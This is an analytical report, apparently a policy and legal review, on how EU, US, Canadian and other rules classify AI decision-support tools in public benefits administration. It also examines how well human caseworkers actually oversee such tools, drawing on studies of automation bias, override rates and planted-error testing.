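Classification starts with the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An official's involvement cannot change that purpose, so it does not remove a tool from the high-risk class. Human oversight is itself a duty for high-risk tools, so it would be circular to exempt a tool for having it. A provider therefore cannot avoid the classification by adding a line to the manual that a person must approve every result.

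Article 6(3) then lets some listed tools out again if they do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The preamble to the Act explains this as having no "impact on the substance, and thereby the outcome, of decision-making". A tool qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions, which the Commission wants authorities to interpret narrowly:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting scans into text, sorting documents into fixed folders or detecting duplicates. A tool that scores documents, or marks them as more or less useful, does more than this.
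- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for instance by polishing a finished text. The improvement must not alter anyone's rights or legal position.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, after officials have made their own assessments. It must not replace or influence those assessments without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work, such as indexing, searching or translating. A specific recommendation or evaluation of the case is no longer preparation.

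None of these conditions exempts a tool that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as someone's economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Merely grouping people by age or sex is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement about them.

In the Commission's examples, similar tools can fall on either side of the line, depending on whether their output evaluates the individual case. The wording of the advice and who signs the decision make no difference. A chatbot that tells a case handler the applicant's age falls under an exception. A chatbot that answers the handler's legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk, even though the handler remains responsible for the final decision. A search tool that retrieves the relevant provisions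 and internal guidelines without analysing the case could count as preparatory.

The Commission's treatment of summaries is less convincing. It would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefit decision, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But every summary leaves something out, and omitting a hospital letter has much the same effect as marking it "less useful", which the Commission regards as a value judgement when a sorting tool does it.

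The proviso about reviewing the reports is meant to prevent this harm, but the provider is the wrong party to judge whether it is met. The provider assesses its own tool before any office uses it, and cannot know whether caseworkers with a backlog will open the reports. If the provider claims the exception, neither it nor the agency has to meet the duties for high-risk systems for that tool. The provider must still document its assessment and register the tool in an EU database, and a supervisory authority can reclassify the tool and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

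### Linked tools and general-purpose assistants

The Commission judges linked systems as a whole, because a provider might otherwise divide a decisive tool into several harmless ones. If the systems' combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, they count as a single high-risk system, even if some modules would be exempt alone. A procedural function keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to outputs that materially influence the examination of the case.

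This matters for the housing office because it bought its summary, score and letter as one product. The score is profiling because it predicts a person's behaviour from personal data. The summary could be exempt if the office had bought it separately and the caseworker checked the sources. But the summary feeds the letter, and both appear beside a fraud score, so the summary is very probably not exempt.

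Caseworkers could also use a general assistant that was not sold as a benefits tool. In the general part of its draft, the European Commission treats such a product as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. If the provider clearly excluded them and the office still uses the assistant to process benefit claims, the office may have changed the assistant's intended purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, it could then take on the provider's duties, which few local offices could realistically perform.

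### When the AI Act's duties begin

The Commission's draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has been published, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.

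The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the housing office bought its tool today and the provider did not significantly change the design, the office could use it for more than three and a half years before the high-risk rules applied, though Article 22 of the GDPR would apply throughout.

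Under the same amendment, providers that claim an exception no longer have to enter a summary of their grounds in the database. An agency that looks up a tool before buying it can see which exception the provider relies on, but would have to ask the provider for its grounds.

A tool can be high-risk under the AI Act without being decisive. Many high-risk tools leave the official free to disagree, and such a tool could still be "instrumental and supportive" under Article 14 of Italy's AI law. The AI Act identifies tools influential enough to need safeguards, but it does not determine whether the official or the software decided a given case.

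### Principal basis and assistance in North America

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) governs how federal agencies use AI. It classes a use as high-impact when the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to housing and government services. Because the wording is "a" rather than "the" principal basis, a use can qualify even if the decision has other principal bases. A use can also be high-impact despite human oversight, which is similar to the Commission's position.

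"Principal basis" is a narrower test than "materially influencing". Suppose income and rent determine nearly every housing claim, and a high fraud score only prompts the caseworker to ask for six more months of bank statements. Some applicants then give up. The score has materially influenced who receives the benefit, but an agency could plausibly argue that it was not a principal basis for any decision. The memorandum limits this argument by presuming that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding on requests for federal benefits.

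Canada's federal rules on automated decision-making apply largely regardless of how much a system influences a decision. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, including simple rule-based systems, so a department cannot avoid it by calling a tool auxiliary. The department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels according to its likely effects.

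The directive allows decisive systems only at the two lower levels, where the system may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, the system must be auxiliary, so a person must make the final decision and the procedure must include specific points at which people intervene. This order is sensible because the agency works out how much harm an error could do before working out how much of the decision it may hand over. But the directive has no test of its own for whether the person really decides, so an official could comply with its wording by signing without thought.

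### The housing-benefit tool under each test

The table below applies the tests to four functions as if the office had bought each separately. The American and Canadian rules bind only federal bodies, so in those rows the office is federal. The queue, which was not in the earlier example, automatically pays claims with a low fraud score and sends only flagged files to a caseworker.

| Test | Summary | Fraud score | Draft letter | Queue |
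|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, "solely" | Not caught if she examines the case | Not caught if she examines the case | Caught if she signs without considering the case | Caught for files that no person sees |
| SCHUFA, "draws strongly" | Unlikely, since it gives no verdict | Caught if outcomes largely depend on it | Arguable if its proposed outcome nearly always stands | Caught for unseen files; possible for flagged ones |
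| UK, "meaningful" involvement | Not caught if she can and does check the file | Depends on her review; profiling counts towards a finding of automation | Caught if she only signs | Caught for unseen files |
| EU AI Act, "materially influencing" | Exempt if she reviews the source documents | High-risk, because it profiles | High-risk if it proposes the outcome | High-risk |
| US, "a principal basis" | Probably not caught | Caught if it is a main ground for the decision | Caught if the outcome comes from the tool | Caught |
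| Canada, "assists or replaces" | Covered | Covered | Covered if it proposes the outcome | Covered |

How the draft letter is classified depends on the order of work. In the office as described, the tool writes a letter of grant or refusal and the caseworker then reads it, so the letter is a recommendation. If she first recorded her decision and reasons, and the tool then put them into clear language, it would be improving a completed human activity. The Commission's benefit examples do not include a letter-writing tool, but this reading follows from its general explanation of the exceptions. The change would require almost nothing of the office, and the caseworker would have to form her own view before seeing the tool's output.

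A true statement about human review can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a benefit, and the tool flags 150 of them for human review and approves the rest. The office can truthfully announce that a person makes every refusal decision, but software alone has decided 850 cases. An approval can still harm an applicant. If the program misreads a rent figure, a family may receive 300 a month when the law entitles it to 420, and no official will have checked.

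A caseworker decides the 150 flagged applications, but the tool has already affected those applicants. They wait longer and have to produce more evidence, and the caseworker knows that each file reached her because the software flagged it. The Commission classes fraud flagging as high-risk for similar reasons, citing the extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal that can follow. Article 22 is harder to apply to the flag, because a few days' wait is hardly a "similarly significant" effect, but three months without rent money could well be.

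### An agent that prepares the whole case

AI agents make all these tests harder to apply. Suppose the housing office replaces its tool with an agent that gathers the evidence, contacts the applicant and proposes an outcome. The agent retrieves an applicant's bank data, detects that her deposits do not match her payslips, and writes to her, giving her 14 days to reply. She is in hospital and does not reply. The agent records the income as unproven and proposes a refusal. The caseworker reads the whole file carefully, agrees and signs.

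The agent determined what evidence the reviewing official saw. It chose to write to the applicant rather than telephone the applicant's employer, set the deadline, and interpreted the applicant's silence. A caseworker who had done this work herself might have remembered that the same applicant mentioned an operation in the spring. By the time the official looked at the file, the evidence supported only one result. On most accounts her involvement still counts as meaningful, because she had authority and time and considered all the available data.

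Article 22 was written with a single decision in mind. A letter asking for documents probably does not affect anyone significantly enough to count, and a human writes the final refusal. Since SCHUFA treated a credit score as a decision, a court could perhaps treat the agent's finding of "income unproven" as one too, if refusals regularly followed from it. But the applicant would have to know about the finding before she could rely on it.

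The example is easier to classify under the AI Act. Proposing an outcome is enough to make the agent high-risk, and the Commission expressly extends its rule on linked systems to agents whose coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. An office could not avoid this classification by presenting each step as procedural.

The case is less clear if the office removes the final proposal and keeps the rest. Flagging an incomplete form so that the applicant can correct it may be a narrow procedural task, and collecting documents seems preparatory. But choosing which discrepancies to pursue, and when to stop, involves judgement about the individual case. On the Commission's reasoning, that should keep the agent in the high-risk class, although a provider assessing its own system would be tempted to conclude otherwise.

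Under the American memorandum, the agency would have to identify which output was a principal basis for the refusal. The proposal is the obvious candidate, but the file the agent assembled may have mattered more. The Canadian directive clearly covers the agent, because the agent assists with the decision. At the higher impact levels, the directive also requires human intervention during the procedure. This requirement suits agents unusually well, because the office could have a person step in when the deadline expires, while a telephone call could still change the evidence.

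China's 2026 opinions distinguish the user's decisions from the agent's, and that distinction could help here. An office that applied it to every step of a benefit claim would have to decide in advance who may set a deadline and who may treat an applicant's silence as a failure to prove income. This would protect the applicant better than a general promise that an official makes the final decision.

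### Form and influence

Read literally, "solely automated" is a formal test of whether a person took part. The Canadian requirement that a person make the final decision at the higher levels is also a formal test. "Meaningful human involvement" goes further and concerns the quality of the official's contribution, but an attentive official can satisfy it even when an agent or a summary shapes everything she sees. The tests in SCHUFA and the American memorandum depend on how much the output influenced the result. The AI Act's test also depends on influence, but the provider predicts it from the tool's intended purpose before anyone has used the tool. Canada's definition of scope covers any system that assists with the judgement, whatever its influence and whether or not a person took part.

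Agencies like tests of form because a manager can check before launch that the procedure includes a caseworker, and can prove it later with a signature. These checks don't show how much the tool influences decisions. For that, she needs records of how often caseworkers depart from the tool, and preferably some files they decide without seeing its output, for comparison. Even a high rate of departure proves little if caseworkers correct only the wording of letters and never the outcome.

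The word "supportive" in the Chinese guidelines and in Italy's Article 14 could refer to a system's formal role or to its influence on decisions. The housing office met the formal reading when it gave the caseworker a signature field, but it would have to study what its caseworkers do with the score to know whether it meets the other.

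## Whether officials really decide

A housing office that studies how its caseworkers use the fraud score may find that they make opposite errors. One caseworker refuses a claim because the tool's summary gives an income that appears on none of the payslips she has open. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows it to be wrong. Another caseworker saw the tool make a silly mistake and has ignored its advice ever since, even when the advice was right. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

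Automation bias can also lead an official to do nothing. If a claim with a forged tenancy contract gets a low score, the caseworker may pay it without looking at the contract, because nothing prompted her to. Researchers call this an error of omission, and acting on bad advice an error of commission.

Rules that require human review assume that officials can mostly avoid both failings.

### Green's argument against human-oversight rules

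Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that officials can't effectively oversee the algorithms they use. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world, comprising 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on controversial risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

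Rules that limit AI to an auxiliary role let an agency use a tool that it would not trust to decide alone, on the understanding that an official will catch the tool's errors and biases and notice the cases it does not fit. These rules therefore protect people only if officials can do this.

Green's next premise is that they cannot do it reliably, and he goes through what "meaningful" review is supposed to consist of:

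- **Authority to disagree.** Most officials in high-stakes settings already have it and often use it badly. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London erred the other way. They judged face-recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate.
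- **Understanding the tool.** In several experiments, explanations led people to trust recommendations more, including wrong ones.
- **Weighing all the evidence.** Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to verify. Even people who don't defer to a risk score give more weight to risk once they have seen one, usually without noticing.

He also gives a general reason to expect these results, drawn from older research on automation. An agency typically buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions.

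Green argues that if human review does not work, requiring it does harm, because it makes a faulty tool look safe enough to adopt. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and it must then be good enough to justify that influence.

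The rule also moves the blame from the people who chose the tool to the official who used it last. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong face-recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Green wants agencies to justify each tool in writing before they use it, with evidence that any planned human review works, and to get approval from the public or an elected body. He does not conclude that they should remove the official. How much a tool may do would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A well-tested program could apply the housing office's income limit almost alone, but an untested one should have no part in judging whether an applicant had a good reason to be late. For cases between these, officials would decide without the tool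 unless experiments showed that it improved their decisions. Walter's (2023) policy brief on the proposed AI Act similarly recommends testing human oversight and not relying on it if it fails.

### What the argument leaves standing

Green's critique of *Loomis* succeeds against the court's reasoning but not against auxiliary tools in general, because an official can sometimes let a tool's advice change her mind without ever being bound by it.

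His claim that officials override "in detrimental ways" also depends on what counts as a mistake. A tool usually predicts one thing, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, while the official must by law weigh several factors. A caseworker who accepts a late application despite a high fraud score may have found the applicant's reason convincing, which the score does not measure. Her override is wrong only if the law left her no choice or she misjudged the facts. This argument is weaker in the American bail cases, where lawful considerations do not easily explain the racial pattern.

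Human review also has purposes other than accuracy. In legal systems that give a power to a named office-holder, a decision may be valid only if she has considered the case. An experiment on accuracy cannot refute that reason for review, but an official who signs letters without reading them doesn't satisfy it.

The most direct evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be taken into care or reported again. The county later discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's real records. As a result, some of the scores staff saw were too low and others were too high.

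De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to study how staff treat wrong scores. They recalculated what the scores should have been and analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Staff seem to have chosen well, because after the visits social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

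Staff investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool's launch, but afterwards their choices matched its risk scores more closely. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

Green knew of this study and treated it as an exception. It is a favourable case. The tool was wrong because it had received wrong data, while the right data were in a system that staff could open, and staff had also heard or read the original report. An official has a much harder task when the data are right but the model's output is wrong. The study does not show that staff could spot the model's own mistakes, because the "true" score is only what the model would have produced with correct inputs. Still, unlike most of the laboratory evidence, the study concerns trained staff making real decisions over 17 months.

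### When reviewers follow the wrong advice selectively

A pair of experiments on judging teachers found selective adherence, the tendency to accept advice more readily when it fits a stereotype one already holds. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They showed no particular deference to the algorithm, and neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion describes their behaviour.

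Selective adherence, the tendency to follow algorithmic advice when it matches one's stereotypes, casts doubt on the idea that human review corrects a biased tool. If a tool gave foreign applicants fraud scores that were too high, the caseworkers who already distrusted those applicants would be the least likely to question the scores.

The European Commission ran a larger test of this idea with about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a discriminatory AI system or one designed to be fair. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house policy unit, the professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions, but not bias by nationality.

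An earlier summary from the EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that participants had "largely ignored AI advice". That is consistent with participants following the fair and unfair systems' advice equally often, because they could have followed both rarely. The professionals could not tell the fair system's advice from the unfair one's, but they were not especially deferential to either.

Discrimination is often visible only across many cases. A caseworker who sees a score of 74 for one foreign applicant cannot know that a citizen with the same file would have scored 58. Somebody has to compare hundreds of scores to find that out, however carefully the caseworker reads each file.

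### Advice from language models

Most of this research concerns scores and short recommendations, whereas language models write paragraphs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) gives two reasons why people may check these less. Fluent explanations make advice seem more credible, and a model sounds equally confident on every subject, so users who can't check the advice themselves have little basis for judging it.

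*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested such advice on 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide claims. Between May and July 2025, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. The questions were deliberately hard and drew on real errors by government offices. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions into the test in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53% to 100%.

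| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbot clearly helped the caseworkers, but they would have scored at least 20 points higher if they had simply copied the best chatbots, so they did not improve on a good chatbot's answers. When asked whether officials correct a tool, agencies often respond with evidence that the tool improves officials' decisions. That evidence does not show that officials correct the tool.

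Wrong suggestions made participants much less accurate. On the 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without a chatbot, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 75% to about 30%, apparently misleading many people who would otherwise have answered correctly. But only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

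These figures can be used to estimate roughly how accurate a chatbot must be to help. Over all 35 questions, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 35 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 19.5, so a chatbot would raise average accuracy if it were right more than about 36% of the time. Advice is riskiest on the easy questions, which officials can usually answer without help. On those, a correct suggestion added only about 10 points and a wrong one took away about 45, so the chatbot would have to be right more than about 81% of the time.

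Real chatbots are close to that threshold. The one that inspired the experiment answered 85% of the study's questions correctly. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a set of 459 SNAP questions, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at about 77%, though newer models may do better. A chatbot probably makes fewer of its mistakes on easy questions, which would reduce the danger.

Unlike office staff, participants in the experiment were not supposed to look anything up, so they could not check a suggestion against the rules. They spent a median of 37 or 38 seconds on each question, and no one's food benefits depended on their answers. Staff with a policy manual and a real client might catch more errors.

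Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, worked with officials who do decide claims. Colorado's unemployment agency let eight of its adjudicators test a language model that suggests follow-up questions to a claimant or employer, for example about why someone left a job. The adjudicators worked on past claims, alternating weeks with and without the model, and produced 788 drafts. Six of the agency's quality reviewers and senior managers compared drafts without knowing which had been written with the model.

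All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said it was important to edit its drafts, which most legal tests would count as active involvement. Yet reviewers had no clear preference for the drafts written with the model, and it saved an average of only four seconds. Adjudicators asked slightly more questions with the model, 4.3 instead of 3.8. It helped two adjudicators more, and they said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Their drafts were weaker than their colleagues' when they worked without the model, but about as good when they used it.

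Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires the agency had actually sent, by 54% to 31%, with the rest tied. They also preferred what adjudicators wrote in the trial without the model to those questionnaires, by 56% to 26%. The first comparison alone therefore doesn't show that the model improved the agency's work. The improvement may have come from having no backlog, a clearer screen, the choice of participants or their knowing that they were being watched.

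### What an override rate hides

To show that their officials really decide, agencies often cite how frequently those officials override the tool. Suppose the housing office's tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong. Caseworkers override 30 recommendations, but only 10 of those were wrong, so 30 of the tool's errors remain. If the other 20 overrides are mistaken, they add 20 new errors, and review raises the number of wrong decisions from 40 to 50.

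The office could truthfully report that its caseworkers depart from the tool in 3% of cases. The same 3% fits very different results:

| Overrides of wrong advice | Overrides of right advice | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 0 | 30 | 70 |

Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right, which is hard to achieve when the tool is good. The caseworkers in the example catch a quarter of the wrong recommendations (10 of 40) and reject only about 2% of the right ones (20 of 960). They still add more errors than they remove, because right recommendations are 24 times as common as wrong ones.

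The same habits would reduce errors if the tool were worse. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the caseworkers would correct 50 of them and wrongly change about 17 of the 800 right ones, so errors would fall from 200 to about 167. When an agency improves its tool, human review can therefore go from reducing errors to adding them, even if staff work exactly as before.

The sum is valid only if each case has one right answer and all errors are equally bad. The first condition holds for the income limit, but often not for late applications, which involve discretion. The second rarely holds. If the 10 errors caught were wrongful refusals that would have made families lose their homes, and the 20 new ones were small overpayments, the review may have been worthwhile.

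Studies of real and simulated review show how little the overall rate of agreement reveals. Caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment said they followed the chatbot about 70% of the time, and their agreement did not change significantly with its quality. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). An auditor who saw only that they rejected about 30% of the advice might have concluded that they were exercising independent judgment.

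In Allegheny County, a high enough score for the risk of removal from home marked a report for "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. They still dropped 34% of all marked reports and 43% of those marked by mistake. Staff were somewhat better than chance at spotting the mistakes, but they investigated the other 57% of the wrongly marked reports.

So an office needs two rates: how often its officials reject wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. It can't calculate either from ordinary case records alone, because they don't show which advice was wrong.

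### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a benefits tool, these duties start in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules.

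Unusually, the article names automation bias, but it treats it mainly as a problem of awareness. It sets no minimum rate at which officials must catch errors and does not expressly require anyone to show that review reduces errors. It sets out a concrete procedure only for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

"Effectively" could still be read to require more than this. If the housing office's caseworkers caught 2 of every 40 wrong recommendations, it would be hard to argue that they were overseeing the tool effectively, however good the manual was. A supervisory authority that took the word seriously would ask how the review is designed and request measurements of how well it works.

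### Judging before the advice appears

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into two main kinds. The first helps users understand how reliable the system is, through explanations or statements of certainty. The second gets users to consider the evidence themselves, and includes "cognitive forcing", such as asking them for a preliminary decision before showing them the advice.

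In the experiments Green reviews, cognitive forcing sometimes improved joint decisions, while explanations often did not. Green treats cognitive forcing as promising rather than proven, and the experiments do not establish how it works over years in a busy office. It can be expected to help because it makes caseworkers form a view of their own, which they might not otherwise do. A caseworker who has written "grant, hospital letter explains the delay" has to abandon that view to follow a recommendation to refuse.

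The method removes much of the time saving the agency hoped for, because the official has to do the whole job first. It can also make her cling to a wrong first opinion when the tool is right. That risk matters because caseworkers in Los Angeles lost many points by rejecting good suggestions. They scored only 65% on hard questions with a chatbot that was always right.

An office could limit the extra work by asking caseworkers for a first judgement only in discretionary decisions, in refusals, or in a random sample of files. The sample would also show how often caseworkers change their minds after seeing the advice, and in which direction. Green also thinks it worth testing tools that support the work without recommending an outcome. The housing tool could show which documents bear on the reason for lateness without proposing a refusal.

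Article 14 requires none of these designs. Because the provider controls what the screen shows, an agency that wants to hide a score until the caseworker has written her note would have to ask for that feature when it buys the tool.

### Equal effort and the Home Office's IPIC tool

If officials can accept advice with a click but must write an explanation to reject it, they have a reason to accept it that is unrelated to the case. The British Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC), which recommends which case or action staff should consider next, has led to a dispute about this. The campaign group Privacy International examined disclosed material about the tool, including training documents that mention recommendations on deportations, immigration bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. The group reports that officials must give an explanation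 if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it.

The Home Office describes the tool differently. It says, in a statement quoted by the data-protection regulator (the ICO), that IPIC "provides recommendations only", works with business rules and does no profiling. A member of staff accepts or rejects each recommendation, and there are no targets for either.

Both accounts could be true, since officials may have no targets and still find it easier to agree with a tool's recommendations. Privacy International sent its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* to the regulator on 18 August 2025. The 94-page complaint also covers a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring and, according to Computer Weekly, alleges that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

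The unequal paperwork is good evidence of a nudge but weak evidence that the nudge changes officials' decisions. To measure that, the Home Office would have to compare how often officials accept wrong recommendations with and without the extra step. Allegheny County's staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a marked report, which is a bigger obstacle. They still rejected a third of the marked reports, though nobody knows how many more they would have rejected if they hadn't needed approval.

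Agencies also have a good reason to ask officials to explain overrides. Given how American judges used theirs, an agency may want to know why officials depart from a tool and whether they do so more often for some groups. Dropping the explanation would lose that information. It would be better to ask for a short reason whether the official follows the tool or overrides it, preferably one that names a document in the file. "Refused, because the March payslip shows 2,000" takes a few seconds to write and requires the caseworker to have found the payslip. Stock phrases would defeat the purpose, and managers should expect them once the queue gets long.

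Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it does not specify how easy overriding must be. A reject button followed by a long form would meet the wording of that requirement, but it is less certain that it would let people oversee the system "effectively".

### Time, authority and training

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that people are most likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to attend to. The research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review also links overreliance to time pressure and complex tasks. The Colorado trial suggests the same, though its design cannot separate the effect of time from that of the adjudicators' other advantages.

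An agency that counts on an AI tool to halve its handling time has probably left caseworkers too little time to review the tool's output. A caseworker who handles 30 files in a day of seven and a half hours has 15 minutes for each. If the office buys the tool so that she can handle 60, she has seven and a half minutes to read the summary, check it against the sources, consider the recommendation and correct the letter.

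Time helps only if she can also see the original documents. De-Arteaga and colleagues regard continued access to the underlying records as a key reason the hotline staff resisted wrong scores. If the housing office's summary is on the screen and the hospital letter is two clicks away, she may be tempted to rely on the summary and not notice that it omits the letter.

Officials need formal authority to disagree with an AI system, because without it they cannot correct its errors. The judges and police in Green's examples had ample authority but lacked a good way of telling when to use it. Authority can also have little practical effect if a manager questions every override and never an acceptance, so Article 26's requirement of "authority" ought to cover how supervisors respond as well as what the job description permits.

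According to research Green cites, training can reduce some forms of automation bias but does not eliminate it. Years of experience made little difference in the Los Angeles experiment. These findings weaken the part of Article 14 that relies on officials remaining aware of the bias, because people often do not notice that a tool has changed what they pay attention to.

Practice without the tool may matter more than warnings about it. Allegheny's staff had screened calls before the score existed and knew how to read the records themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people hired after the launch would do as well. If they would not, review will get worse as experienced staff retire, even if the office changes nothing. An office needs to decide some files without a score or summary anyway, for comparison, and doing so would also maintain the skill.

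### Planted errors

The most direct way to find out whether officials catch errors is to insert some and count how many they catch. Gosciak and colleagues deliberately included wrong suggestions in their test. Because they knew which suggestions were wrong, they could measure exactly how much damage these did, which ordinary case records would not have allowed.

A housing office could adapt the method by taking closed files for which senior staff have agreed on the right outcome, as Colorado did with past claims for a different purpose. It would add wrong advice to some files and mix them with files where the advice is right. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, such as an invented income, a hospital letter missing from the summary, or a high fraud score with no evidence to support it. Officials may be good at spotting invented figures but bad at noticing omissions, and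 an average detection rate across all errors would hide this difference.

The files with correct advice are as important as those with planted errors, because without them caseworkers who reject everything would appear to perform perfectly. If the office knows how often caseworkers reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, and can estimate how often the tool is wrong, it can calculate whether review reduces errors, as in the example of the 1,000 cases.

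A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often caseworkers catch errors. If they catch 10 of 40 planted errors, the observed rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%. That is enough to reject a claim that they catch nearly everything, but not to rank individual caseworkers. People who know they are being tested may also take more care than usual, which would inflate the result. Adding test files to the normal queue unannounced reduces this problem, provided that staff know the practice exists and no test decision can reach a real applicant.

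The office should repeat the test after each major change to the tool, and periodically even without one, because officials' use of it can change over time. It also needs to decide beforehand how it would respond to a bad result. If caseworkers catch few of the tool's errors in applying the income limit, the office might improve the tool and reduce review, where the law allows full automation. If they catch few of its errors in judging why someone applied late, the office cannot leave that judgement to the tool, so it would have to redesign the review or stop showing caseworkers the tool's recommendation.

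## What the public can know about a government system

System-level transparency concerns what outsiders can learn about an AI tool that a government office uses. The office can plant errors in its caseworkers' files to measure how often the caseworkers catch them, but it does not have to share the results outside the office. Applicants may not even know that the tool exists.

How much an agency should disclose depends on who will use the information. For the housing-benefit tool, the public needs to know that the office scores applicants for fraud, which company supplied the score and how often it is wrong. An applicant needs to know that the tool was used in her case, because otherwise she has no reason to question it. An auditor needs the program, the version in use and preferably a way to run test cases. A court needs enough information to check whether the program follows the law, and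 it can often examine confidential material without publishing it.

Agencies sometimes blur the distinction between openness to auditors and openness to the public. If an auditor has inspected a tool under a confidentiality agreement, the agency can truthfully call it open to scrutiny even though the public knows nothing about it. Anyone can read a promotional web page about a tool, but it doesn't give an auditor enough information to inspect the tool.

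### Registers, statements and notices

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body describes one algorithmic tool. The government published the first version in November 2021, and the pilots initially produced six reports, according to OECD OPSI, an observatory of public-sector innovation. The template has a plain-language summary for general readers and a detailed part for experts, according to Uniandes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports that the records cover the data, the underlying technology, risk management and the role of staff.

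Central government departments must use the standard, while UK government guidance only encourages other public bodies to do so. Departments committed to publishing a record by the end of 2025 for each tool within the standard's scope that they had identified by March 2025. They met the deadline, and a later count found 125 records in total.

We can tell little from that number about how complete the register is. Departments identified the tools themselves, the commitment did not cover their attached public bodies, and outsiders have no full list to compare with the register. The guidance also lets bodies withhold information that could endanger health and safety, prejudice law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a process.

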